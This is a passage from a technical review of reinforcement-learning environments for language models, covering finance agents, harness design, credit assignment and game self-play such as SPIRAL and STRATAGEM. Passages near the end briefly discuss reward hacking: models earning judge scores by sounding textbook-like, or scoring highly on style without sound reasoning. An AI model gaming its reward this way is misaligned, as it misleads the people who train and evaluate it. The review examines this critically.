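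Snorkel found that training on single-table questions alone worked best, by 4.7 points over a mixture with harder questions and 1.5 points over a staged sequence. This finding is uncertain, partly because it is a vendor's internal result and rLLM's documentation describes the training but not the comparison. rLLM set aside 558 questions for testing. On a test of that size, two equally good models would often differ by 1.5 points by chance, and even the 4.7-point gap falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is safer to conclude that the harder questions brought no clear benefit than that they did harm.

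A project in the opposite direction suggests that finance training can teach general research skills. AgentScope's *How to Train a Finance Deep Research Agent* describes reinforcement learning on about 1,000 finance questions that required long written reports. The reward favoured well-supported analysis and included checks on facts, citations and presentation. On DeepResearch Bench, which covers many subjects, the trained agent scored 0.479 on finance and 0.475 on everything else. An ordinary Qwen3-30B scored 0.184 on finance and 0.118 on everything else.

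If the training had mainly taught finance, the finance score should have been the highest. The similar scores fit AgentScope's view that the agent learned a research process. They also fit a simpler possibility, that it learned to write the kind of report that graders score highly, since citations rose from about 10 to 21 in the case study. All of these figures come from the developer.

### Training on financial judgment

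Some financial work involves no tools. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026), researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater trained Qwen3-235B on six such tasks. In each, the model reads a document and makes a decision, such as whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates, or where the boilerplate in an email begins. In one example, investors judged an article about Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant and one about threatened tariffs on China relevant, although both concern geopolitics and markets.

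The initial training labels came from vendors whose staff were not experts, and many of the labels were wrong. The researchers trained a model on these labels and then ran it on the same examples. When the model's output differed from the label, they sent the example for a decision to Bridgewater's investors, who therefore did not have to check every example. The final evaluation used a separate test set.

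| Model and method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leading commercial models, brief instructions | about 50% |
| Best commercial model tested, improved instructions | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B with standard GRPO | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B with the final method | 84.7% |

Written instructions from experts raised the commercial models' scores from about 50% to the mid-70s. Training on labels raised scores further, and the final model cost 13.8 times less per task than the commercial alternative. Bridgewater's own version of the article credits labels that record its investors' taste, as distinct from public financial text. That is plausible, but the researchers give no score for the model trained on uncorrected labels, saying only that it "performed poorly", so how much the labels contributed is unknown.

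They did measure how much the training procedure contributed. The final method took its batches from one task at a time, in rotation. Without this rotation, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 72.2%, although the documents, labels and tasks were the same. A change outside the environment therefore moved the score by 12.5 points, which counts against the strong claim that the environment determines what a model learns.

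The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the numbers come from an internal evaluation. Thinking Machines Lab also sells the training service that Bridgewater used. Even so, the study is a useful counterexample to a general preference for multi-turn training, because it shows that single-turn training can work very well when the target is also a single judgment. Each task needed one reading and one answer, and GRPO on such tasks added almost 29 points.

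### How much of a finance score tool skill can explain

The DIVE experiments provide the best available estimate because Chen and colleagues trained versions of their model on every combination of four subjects: finance, medicine, biology and academic research. None of the training tasks came from Finance Agent, but 169 of the 373 tools supplied financial data, so the headline gain reflects both skill with tools and practice in finance. Comparing the combinations makes it possible to separate the two. The figures below are average Finance Agent scores after reinforcement learning, and all runs in the same row used the same amount of training data.

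| Subjects in training | Runs with finance (%) | Runs without finance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.0 | 13.3 |
| Two | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Three | 30.0 | 18.0 |
| Four | 34.0 | – |

Training on medicine, biology and academic research, with no finance tasks, raised the model's score from 2.0% to 18.0%, a gain of 16 points. The three-subject runs that included finance gained 28 points on average. By this estimate, general tool skill accounts for a little over half of the improvement. The true share may be higher, because finance also had the largest collection of tools, and some of its advantage could come from that variety rather than the subject. The estimate is rough because the scores seem quite noisy. Adding academic research to finance doubled the data but lowered the score from 22% to 14%.

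The share probably shrinks as models improve. Qwen3-8B started at 2.0%, a level at which a few basic habits could turn many failures into successes. Models that already search and retrieve well lose more of their points on financial modeling and industry conventions, which practice with unrelated tools is unlikely to teach.

The same runs are less favourable to games when the gain from reinforcement learning is separated from the gain from supervised training. Reinforcement learning added an average of 7.9 points in the eight combinations that included finance, but only 2.0 points, or one question in 50, in the seven that did not. The models had already learned to use tools by imitation, so they had little left to learn from other subjects that would help with finance.

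The meaning of the railroad result depends on the model's starting score. If the model began near zero because it mishandled tools, better tool use alone could explain a gain of 10 or 15 points. If it already used tools well, the DIVE runs suggest that training on an unrelated subject would add only about two points, so a gain of 10 would be evidence that the model had learned something more from the game.

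## What the model sees and how it acts: observations, tools and turns

The two versions of the railroad game had the same rules but different interfaces. One model saw a position and picked a move, while the other explored with tools over many steps. The interface affects training because a model practises only the work that the harness doesn't do for it, and the amount of that work can vary considerably.

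### One position in three forms

In this trading game, a ship is in the port of Alder with ten sacks of grain and enough fuel for four days. Birch pays $9 a sack but is five days away. Cedar pays $7, is three days away and sells fuel. The best move is to sail to Cedar, because the ship would run out of fuel on the way to Birch.

The designer could show the model an image of a chart with the ship, the ports, their prices and a fuel gauge. The model then has to read the gauge and judge distances before it can plan its trades. Misreading the gauge loses as much reward as making a poor decision, so a model with weak vision would mostly be practising perception. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses image observations for real games, with agents that see only the GameBoy's screen and act only through its buttons.

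A full text description would list the ship's fuel and the price and distance of every port. The model would no longer have to perceive anything, and would practise comparing options and doing arithmetic. A designer can easily help too much, for example by having the harness add a list of ports within range. Cedar would be the only entry, so the model would have nothing left to work out.

With a partial view and tools, the model is told only that its ship is at Alder with grain to sell. Its tools return a port's price, the distance to a port or the fuel level. The model has to choose what information to request, format each request correctly, keep track of the answers and stop searching at some point. It can also compare prices and set off for Birch without checking the fuel, a mistake that is less likely when it has the full description.

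Of these, the partial view is the most like financial research, where a model must find the right filing before it can calculate anything. The partial view also requires more than one turn, because a lookup is useless if the attempt ends before the model reads the result. An image or a full description works with any number of turns.

### What single-turn training leaves out

In a single-turn version of the trading game, the model can reason at length and correct its arithmetic before it answers, so training can strengthen that kind of checking. But the model cannot request a missing fact, or see that a plan has failed and try another, so training never rewards either skill.

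In a multi-turn version both can happen, and both gain credit when the attempt succeeds. In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined what a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from this kind of training on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. The model first imitated a stronger model and then trained with GRPO. The researchers compared 100 attempts from before the GRPO stage with 100 from after it.

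In one harness, general-purpose shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of the model's tool calls as it switched to purpose-built tools. In another, it more often read back what it had written to check that the change had worked. It also recovered from failed commands more often, but recovery remained the weakest of the abilities that Yu and colleagues measured. Multi-turn training therefore allows the model to learn recovery but does not guarantee that it will learn it well. One likely reason is that recovery is rewarded only when something goes wrong and the attempt still succeeds, which is rare for a weak model. The researchers suspect that recovery needs its own training data.

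### Twenty steps and one reward

The drawback of multi-turn training is that one final reward has to cover every step. Yu and colleagues write the reward for step t of an attempt that ends at step T as

reward at step t = γ^(T − t) × final reward

They typically set the discount factor γ to 1, which gives every step the whole final reward.

Suppose an attempt at the trading game takes 20 steps and succeeds. At step 7 the model checks the distance to Birch and finds that the ship cannot reach it. At step 12 it looks up Cedar's price again, although the first answer is still in its record. If two of the four attempts in the group succeed, each successful attempt has an advantage of +1, so the decisive distance check and the wasted price lookup both get +1. In a failed attempt from the same group, an equally sensible distance check gets −1.

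A smaller discount factor does not solve the problem. With γ at 0.95, the decisive call at step 7 receives 0.51 of the final reward, while the wasted call at step 12 receives 0.66 because it came later.

Averaging over many attempts helps separate useful actions from useless ones. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the distance check appears in 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Its average advantage is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or +0.6. If the repeated lookup appears in 30% of both, its average advantage is zero. Training would eventually favour the distance check, but only after enough attempts for the noise to cancel. It could still reinforce some useless actions. A model that investigates thoroughly may both check distances and repeat lookups. Repeated lookups would then be more common in successful attempts, and training would reinforce them even though they don't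 help.

Turn-level credit is the remedy. It scores each turn by how much the turn changed the chance of success:

credit for step t = estimated chance of success after the step − estimated chance before it

If the distance check raises the chance from 0.40 to 0.70, it earns a credit of 0.30. The repeated lookup leaves the chance at 0.70, so it earns nothing. The credits for an attempt add up to the total change in the chance from start to finish, so a model cannot earn more by adding unnecessary calls.

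Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, used this formula to salvage the useful parts of failed programming attempts. They gave a large model each complete attempt and its outcome, and asked it to estimate the chance of success at certain key steps. They then filled in estimates for the steps between, selected stretches in which the estimate kept rising by at least 0.05 per step, and trained a smaller model to imitate only those stretches. The selected stretches mostly contained searching through the code, finding the relevant file and partly diagnosing the fault. This was supervised training, but the same step-to-step differences in the estimate could replace the shared advantage in reinforcement learning.

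The method depends on the accuracy of the estimates. Strictly speaking, a model that has been told an attempt failed should estimate a zero chance of success at every step. The estimates are therefore judgments of progress, and a step that only looks diligent could receive credit. A designer could instead restart the game from each point many times and count the successes, which is more reliable but requires far more attempts.

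### Transfer from single moves in Play to Generalize

Skills learned through single-turn training on a game can still transfer. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a method they call ViGaL (Visual Game Learning) to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images, on two games.

In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 board and die if they hit a wall or a body. A normal game takes many moves, but each training example was a single position from a game played by a separate program. The model received a picture of the board and the coordinates in text, and had to name the best next move and the moves that would kill its snake. In Rotation, the model saw an object before and after a turn and had to say whether the turn was 90 or 180 degrees. Xie and colleagues made about 36,000 examples for each game. A correct answer earned 1 point and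 a correct format 0.1. The training algorithm, RLOO, resembles GRPO but compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts in its group.

They then tested the model on questions about pictures. The figures are average percentages of correct answers. CLEVR+ contains arithmetic problems about scenes of 3D blocks, and the last column covers college-level subjects from art to medicine.

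| Model | Mathematics | Geometry | CLEVR+ | College subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained on Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 | 46.2 |
| Trained on Rotation | 49.3 | 57.9 | 80.7 | 45.9 |
| Trained on both | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 | 47.7 |
| MM-Eureka, trained on mathematics | 50.1 | 28.4 | 79.3 | 46.4 |

Training on both games added 26.8 points on CLEVR+ and 12.3 on geometry, but only 2.9 on mathematics and 2.0 on college subjects. The most useful comparison is MM-Eureka, which started from the same family of model but was trained on mathematics problems. The game-trained model matched MM-Eureka on mathematics despite being trained only on Snake and Rotation.

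The game-trained model's 28.7-point lead over MM-Eureka on geometry is less convincing. MM-Eureka scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the untrained model scored 45.6%, and it beat the game-trained model on the other by 53.1% to 51.0%. A drop that large looks more like a failure to give answers in the expected form than a loss of geometrical ability.

On seven Atari games that it had not trained on, the model's combined score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pacman accounted for 700 points of the increase, because its scores run much higher than the others'. Five of the seven scores rose, Pong stayed the same and Breakout fell from 9 to 0. General visual ability barely changed, from 72.4% before training to 72.2% after.

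Xie and colleagues also removed or changed one part of the Snake training at a time. The average below covers mathematics, geometry and CLEVR+.

| Version of Snake training | Average | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.1 | 47.7 |
| Full version | 62.3 | 49.4 |
| No reasoning instructions in the prompt | 59.5 | 48.0 |
| Reward for the best move only | 59.6 | 48.2 |
| Reward based on random moves | 49.4 | 47.5 |
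| No limit on difficulty | 60.6 | 48.8 |
| 16,000 examples | 60.1 | 48.9 |
| Text without the picture | 59.6 | 48.5 |
| Supervised training on the same game data | 47.2 | 38.0 |

Rewarding the model for naming fatal moves as well as the best move raised the average score by 2.7 points. Xie and colleagues report a gain of 1.8 in their text, apparently because they give the full version's average there as 61.4, although its three component scores average 62.3. Because of the same discrepancy, the gain from the reasoning instructions is 1.9 points in the text and 2.8 in the table.

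Randomising the reward was the most informative change. The model still read boards, wrote out its reasoning and practised the answer format, but it gained almost nothing, so the improvement depended on rewards for correct moves. Supervised training on the same game data lowered the average, so the data alone did not produce the improvement.

No other single change removed more than about a fifth of the average gain, but most of that average comes from CLEVR+. On mathematics, the full version gained 1.7 points, compared with 0.3 without the reasoning instructions. These instructions told the model, for example, to find the nearest apple by Manhattan distance (the number of squares across plus the number up or down). They made less difference in Rotation, where the model gained 1.6 points on mathematics with them and 1.2 without. Confirming differences this small would take repeated training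 runs.

The instructions also weaken the paper's claim that the model saw no equations or worked solutions during training. GPT-4o wrote the instructions, and one of the five hints for Rotation explains how to apply a rotation matrix, with a worked example. The example mislabels a counter-clockwise turn, from (3, 1) to (−1, 3), as clockwise. Responses grew longer when the Snake prompt included instructions, so the instructions may have helped mainly by making the model reason for longer, regardless of their mathematical content.

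Other results suggest that the model learned to use existing abilities more reliably. When Xie and colleagues allowed many tries at each question, the untrained model solved more questions than the game-trained one. Game training was still useful preparation for ordinary training. A model trained on the games and then on about 12,000 mathematics problems scored 51.8% on mathematics, compared with 50.1% for MM-Eureka, which trained on the same problems without the games.

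The skills that improved also depended on the game: Snake helped more with coordinates and algebraic expressions, and Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. This supports the weaker claim that design is one of several influences on transfer, although the two games also had different prompts.

In the reasoning tests, as in training, the model received a question and gave one answer. ViGaL therefore shows single-turn training transferring mainly to single-turn tests, while the railroad experiment tested a single-turn model on work that required tools. A better experiment would give both versions of the railroad model two finance tests, one that supplies the relevant document and one that makes the model search for it. If transfer depends on the training and test interfaces matching, each version should do better on the test that resembles its training. If multi-turn training improves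 reasoning in general, the multi-turn version should outperform the single-turn version on both.

### How much the harness changes performance without training

Before Good Start Labs trained a model on Diplomacy, its staff and outside collaborators built a harness that let ordinary models play it. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) explain in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that earlier systems needed either special training or one of the strongest models because the game state is so complex. Their harness converts the game engine's raw data into text organised by unit. For an Italian army in Venice, it lists the neighbouring territories, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres, with a path to each. The paths depend on the type of unit, since armies cannot cross water. The harness also lists every legal move. With this description, models of 24 billion parameters could finish whole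 games without training on Diplomacy.

Duffy and colleagues replayed single moments of a game many times to find which changes to the prompt reduced failed orders. Repeating the possible moves in a short list helped, as did explaining support orders with 12 examples. Leaving out the record of earlier orders also helped, so a model can do better with less information.

Rewording the instructions had a large effect of its own. With the original instructions, Mistral-Small ordered 58.9% of its units to hold their position, which usually wastes a turn. Instructions with more emphasis on attacking and more examples of support orders cut this to 24.1%. Another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine of ten games as France with the new instructions and three of ten with the old ones. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few games.

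The harness made an even bigger difference in Pokémon. In *The PokéAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) asked models to play Pokémon Emerald as far as the first gym leader, an early boss. Without a harness, the leading models of the time completed effectively none of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations. With a harness made for the game, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player. This harness included a route-finding tool, separate helper agents for battles and puzzles, and a way to condense the record of play.

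The same models did poorly in coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. They made false assumptions about their progress and lost track of their plans over thousands of steps. Karten and colleagues suggest describing a harness by its state representation, tools, memory and feedback, and by any fine-tuning of the model. Without such a breakdown, it is unclear whether a good result in a game comes from the model or from the software around it.

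A harness can also outweigh a large difference between models. In *PokéChamp* (2025), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, a harness searched ahead through possible moves in Pokémon battles. With this harness, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 won 64% of battles against the previous best language-model bot, which used the much stronger GPT-4o.

Financial benchmarks have the same problem. Halluminate, which builds training environments for financial work, has a benchmark of 88 problems about checking a company before buying it. It ran each model in the model's own command-line harness and in a Halluminate harness that combines computer use with tools, and it reports results for every pair of model and harness. A single score per model would not show whether the model or the harness was responsible for the result.

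A helpful harness aids training by raising the success rate, since a model that never succeeds learns nothing from GRPO. But it also does work that the model could have practised. A model trained with a route-finding tool gets little practice at finding routes, and one given a list of legal Diplomacy orders gets little practice at working out which orders are legal. Good Start Labs' later training environment instead gave the model tools for checking legal orders, so the model still had to decide when to check.

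### Training in one harness and testing in another

Several experiments from 2026 tested models in a different harness from the one used in training, and most found that part of the gain from training remained. This suggests that those models learned more than the habits of their training harness.

Yu and colleagues ran the clearest comparison. Using the same tasks and training method, they trained one model only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness for personal assistants, and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together. The figures are percentages of tasks solved on ClawEval, a test of everyday tool use.

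| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Before any training, the same model scored almost three times as high in the ZeroClaw harness as in OpenClaw. Training in ZeroClaw alone added 13.5 points there, 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three harnesses added 9.5 points in OpenClaw and 20.3 in Codex, so training in ZeroClaw alone produced about a third of that gain in OpenClaw and less than a quarter in Codex. Much of what the model learned was specific to a harness, even though the tasks stayed the same.

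Training with a variety of harnesses seems to help, but how a designer uses that variety also matters. *Harness-S* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model with several variants of one harness, each of which corrected different failures. The model kept its advantage over models trained with other methods in two new harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw, and beat a model trained with GRPO on a fixed mixture of harnesses. The *Harness-S* model still scored lower in both new harnesses than in the original one.

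Reinforcement learning may produce skills that transfer better than those learned by imitation. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), researchers trained models to build machine-learning systems in one harness and tested them in others. In one new harness, a 30-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning produced a valid submission 83.9% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the version trained by imitation. A model that learns by copying complete attempts also copies the commands and formats of the harness that produced them, which could explain the gap.

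Imitation sometimes does transfer to a new harness. *SKT* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate attempts at using written guides, called skills. It collected the attempts in one of two harnesses, OpenCode and DeepAgents, and tested the model in the other. The model improved in all four comparisons, by 4.35 to 9.86 points. The two results are compatible if some pairs of harnesses are much more alike than others, but there is no standard way to measure that similarity.

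A designer can also remove part of the harness after training. In *SkillScaffold* (2026), researchers gave a model written advice during training, mainly on tasks it could not solve alone. They tracked tasks on which the advice had helped early in training, and later tested the model on them without the advice. Its success rate without advice rose by 29.6 points in the household simulation ALFWorld and by 16.6 points on the customer support test Tau2. The model seems to have absorbed some of the advice, but the researchers had chosen training tasks on which it initially needed help, and ordinary practice on those tasks would have produced some of the rise.

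The choice of test harness can change whether training appears to have helped or harmed. *CoTrace* (2026) reports tests of models trained for command-line work on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair problems. In a simple third-party harness, the untrained model solved 34.7% of the problems and the version trained by imitation solved 24.7%, so training appeared to have lowered the score by ten points. In a harness developed alongside the trained version, that version solved 35.0%. The number of attempts that ended without a proposed repair fell from 155 to 64, so much of the apparent loss came from failing to submit an answer. The single-turn railroad model may likewise have improved at reasoning about finance but not at the tool use that the finance test required.

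## Rewards, feedback and opponents

The interface limits which behaviours a model can practise, and the reward determines which of them training strengthens. A shortcut that happens to work can receive as much reward as sound reasoning. To teach a general skill, a designer must therefore reward it more often than the shortcut, which a reward for winning doesn't always do.

### One hand of poker

Kuhn Poker is a miniature poker game with three cards: a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. A player can bet a second chip, and the other must then match it (call) or give up the chip they already put in (fold). After a call, the higher card wins.

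Suppose a model holds the Jack and its opponent bets. In one attempt, the model writes that a player with the lowest card should always fold after a bet. In another, it works out that the Jack cannot win, so calling loses two chips and folding loses one. The model folds both times and earns the same reward. Training therefore strengthens both pieces of reasoning equally, although only the calculation would be useful in a mathematics problem.

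With the Queen, a rule of thumb and a calculation can lead to different moves. The opponent must hold the Jack or the King. If p is the chance that it holds the Jack, then

value of calling = 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

Folding is worth −1, so calling with a Queen is better when p, the chance that the opponent is bluffing, is above 1/4. Against an opponent that bets with every King and never with a Jack, p is zero, and always folding the Queen to a bet is correct. If the opponent starts to bluff with more than a third of its Jacks, p rises above 1/4 and always folding loses more chips than calling. A model that calculates can adjust if it detects the bluffing. A changing opponent can therefore favour general reasoning even when the reward is only for winning.

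### Self-play on simple games

A model that plays against itself always has a changing opponent. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on Kuhn Poker, tic-tac-toe and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources that they value differently. The models receive rewards only at the end of a game, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

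The two seats can offer different chances of winning. Moving first helps in tic-tac-toe, for instance, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues correct for this by keeping a running average of the reward for each game and seat:

advantage = reward − running average for that game and seat

Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to nearly none, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. The games and the reward were the same with and without the correction, so the environment alone did not determine what the model learned.

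With the correction, training on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. Its score rose from 30.6% to 40.1% on graduate-level science questions and from 47.2% to 58.5% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Three runs with different random seeds averaged 44.5%, with a margin of 0.5 points. Supervised training on 25,000 games won by a larger model reached only 39.7%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems reached 46.0%, so training on the three games provided most of the benefit of training on mathematics.

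The gain depended heavily on the starting model. Octothinker-8B-Base improved by 8.0 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 and a DeepSeek model already trained to reason improved by 1.4. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, the average of the eight published scores rose from 74.3% before self-play to 75.3% after. The games and rewards were the same in all these runs, so the results support the weaker claim that design is one influence among several.

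### What the opponent contributed

Liu and colleagues also varied the opponent while keeping the game the same. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker against itself, a fixed Mistral-Small-3, or a fixed Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. The figures below are average percentages of correct answers, calculated from their individual test results.

| Training on Kuhn Poker | Six mathematics tests | Two general tests | All eight |
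|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| Imitation of winning games | 36.3 | 40.9 | 37.4 |
| Fixed Mistral opponent | 26.3 | 39.6 | 29.6 |
| Fixed Gemini opponent | 29.4 | 45.4 | 33.4 |
| Self-play | 42.0 | 47.4 | 43.4 |

Training by self-play raised scores by 10 points more overall than training against the fixed Gemini opponent, which is strong evidence that the choice of opponent affects transfer. The advantage was largest in mathematics, where training against either fixed opponent lowered the model's scores. On the general tests, training against Gemini added 6.5 points and self-play added 8.5, so most of that gain did not require an improving opponent. The comparison between opponents is more reliable than the comparison with the untrained model, whose general scores come from prompts with worked examples that the trained models did not receive.

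Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a model facing a fixed opponent learns to exploit its weaknesses and then has little reason to learn more, while a model playing itself meets a stronger opponent whenever it improves. As evidence, they cite the model's win rate, which rose against Gemini from 0% at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384, but stayed between 50.9% and 52.3% in self-play against a copy of the model from 16 steps earlier.

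A simpler possible cause is the 0% win rate at the start, since a model that loses every game has no successes to reinforce. Self-play avoids this problem because the two sides are evenly matched. But the lack of wins can explain only the early part of training. At a win rate of 37.5% or 62.5%, a win-or-lose reward still has 94% of its maximum variance, so the model had plenty of wins and losses to learn from.

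The later win rates don't show that the model exploited its opponent either, because a model that wins 62.5% of its games may have become a better player overall. Evidence of exploitation would have to come from how the model played, such as folding every Queen because Gemini rarely bluffed. Training against a rotating set of fixed opponents, all about as strong as the model, would help to show whether a changing opponent or an even match matters.

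Liu and colleagues looked for transferred habits by having GPT-4.1 classify a model's reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, that model worked case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems involve a gamble. The similar rates of case-by-case work are only weak evidence of transfer, because splitting a problem into cases is common in mathematics anyway.

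### Scoring how transferable the reasoning looks

Self-play still gives the same reward to a rule of thumb and a calculation when both win. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, address this by having GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and adjust the advantage. They kept the three games and the starting model from *SPIRAL* and used this formula:

new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

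The transferability score φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning appears:

φ = 0.35 × abstraction + 0.35 × clear structure + 0.30 × use of principles

GPT-4 scores each part 0, 0.5 or 1. It is instructed to check whether the reasoning would still make sense if a neutral label such as "Option A" replaced "King".

The evolution reward ψ runs from −1 to +1 and measures how the reasoning develops over a game:

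ψ = 0.35 × deepening + 0.25 × adaptation + 0.40 × coherence

Here GPT-4 gives each part −1, 0 or +1. It scores only some of the games to keep the cost down, and the others receive the average score of their batch. Scoring adds about $100 to the cost of a training run.

The two scores work differently. The examples below assume a running average of zero and full marks from GPT-4 for the development of the reasoning.

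| Result | Reasoning | φ | ψ | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | General | 1 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Loss | General | 1 | +1 | −0.8 |
| Win | Specific to the game | 0 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Loss | Specific to the game | 0 | +1 | +0.2 |

Multiplying by φ gives the result more weight when the reasoning is general, whether the model wins or loses. General reasoning therefore benefits from φ only if it tends to win. The evolution reward does not have this condition. In the last row, training makes game-specific reasoning more probable even though the model loses with it.

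*SPIRAL* and *STRATAGEM* start from the same model and have eight tests in common, which allows a limited comparison. The first column of results gives the published averages for *SPIRAL*. The second is calculated from Feng and colleagues' results, which include their re-run of *SPIRAL*.

| Training | Published *SPIRAL* results | Results in *STRATAGEM* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| Self-play | 44.5 | 37.5 |
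| Self-play with φ | – | 40.8 |
| Self-play with φ and ψ | – | 43.3 |

In Feng and colleagues' own runs, φ added 3.3 points and ψ added another 2.5. On code generation, the complete method scored 77.9%, barely above the 77.4% for plain self-play. The researchers did not test ψ without φ, so the effect of ψ alone is unknown.

The complete method still scored lower than the original *SPIRAL* model, which equalled or beat it on seven of the eight tests. The amount of training could explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues used about 200 processor-hours, while Feng and colleagues used about 30, on an older type of processor. If the re-run of *SPIRAL* stopped early, the added scores may have helped the model learn faster without raising the level it could eventually reach.

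The largest reported gains also depend on few questions. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the score rose from 10% to 20%, which is three more correct answers. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each AIME question, which gives a steadier figure. Feng and colleagues also compared five weights for ψ on these same benchmarks and used the best one, 0.2, for their main result, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new tests.

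### Style or substance

GPT-4 scores only what the model writes, so the model could earn a higher score by sounding more like a textbook. One of Feng and colleagues' own examples shows this risk. Their trained model, holding the Jack after a bet, writes an "Expected Value Analysis" in which folding loses nothing and calling risks two chips. They present this as a formal calculation, but it counts the chip already paid when the model calls and ignores it when the model folds. The mistake doesn't affect the decision with the Jack, but with the Queen it would lead the model to call only when its chance of winning is above 1/2, instead of 1/4, and so to fold many hands that it should play.

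*SPIRAL* contains a similar example in which style was not rewarded. The problem, as summarized there, asks for three cosmic ages rounded to the nearest power of ten. The trained model sets out three neat cases, but two of its answers, 20 minutes and 400,000 years, are not powers of ten. Liu and colleagues still count all three answers as correct.

Feng and colleagues checked GPT-4's scores against those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 200 games and found substantial agreement. Five graduate students also rated the reasoning, without knowing which model had written it. On a scale of one to five, they gave the complete method 4.06 for abstraction, compared with 3.24 for plain self-play. These checks make it unlikely that the scores reflect a peculiarity of GPT-4, but they don't establish whether the reasoning is better, because all the judges looked for the same visible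 features.

The benchmarks give better evidence of substance, because general-sounding language scores nothing there unless the answer is right. The 3.3-point gain from φ is more credible than the 2.5-point gain from ψ, since φ increases the advantage only of attempts that also do well in the game. The results for different weights suggest that ψ should be used more cautiously. When Feng and colleagues raised its weight from 0.2 to 0.3, the average over all nine tests fell from 47.2% to 43.2%, below the 44.9% that the model reached with φ alone. Rewarding apparent development more heavily made the model worse at finding answers, which is an early sign of reward hacking or simply of unstable training.

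A useful control would shuffle the φ scores among attempts with the same result. The updates would keep the same average size but lose their connection to the text. If the gain disappeared, as it nearly did when Xie and colleagues randomised the reward in Snake, it must have depended on the text of the reasoning, though longer or tidier writing could still have produced it.

### Scoring each move with a puzzle solver

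For some games, a program can judge a move without reading the model's reasoning at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, used solvers for Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way of a red one. For any position, the solver calculates N, the smallest amount of work left. In Sokoban and Rush Hour this is the number of moves to a solution. The credit for a move is

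credit = N before the move − N after it

The best move earns +1, a wasted move 0 and a harmful one less than 0, based on a solver's calculation. *Orchard* also assigns turn-level credit, but bases it on a language model's estimate of progress.

A Sokoban move that pushes a crate into a corner can make the level unsolvable. If this happens when the level is 12 moves from a solution, the move gets a credit of −12. Wang and colleagues compress the credits with an inverse hyperbolic sine so that such moves do not dominate training. This turns −12 into about −3.2 and +1 into about 0.9. They then scale the result to the batch and add a tenth of it to the ordinary advantage for winning.

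The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on each puzzle separately, then tested the models without further training on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online store. Each figure is the average success rate of the three models trained with one method. Like GRPO, its variants GSPO and DAPO reward only the final result. GiGPO also gives credit for individual steps by comparing what happened after similar positions.

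| Training method | Training puzzles | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| GRPO | 44.9 | 27.2 | 17.5 |
| GSPO | 41.9 | 32.1 | 17.3 |
| DAPO | 44.7 | 30.4 | 16.6 |
| GiGPO | 45.4 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| CAST | 62.1 | 37.9 | 22.7 |

Models rewarded only for solving the puzzle became far better at puzzles but on average gained almost nothing elsewhere, while models also given the solver's credits improved on both outside tests. DAPO is the fairest comparison for CAST, because Wang and colleagues built CAST by adding the credits to DAPO and changed nothing else about the reward.

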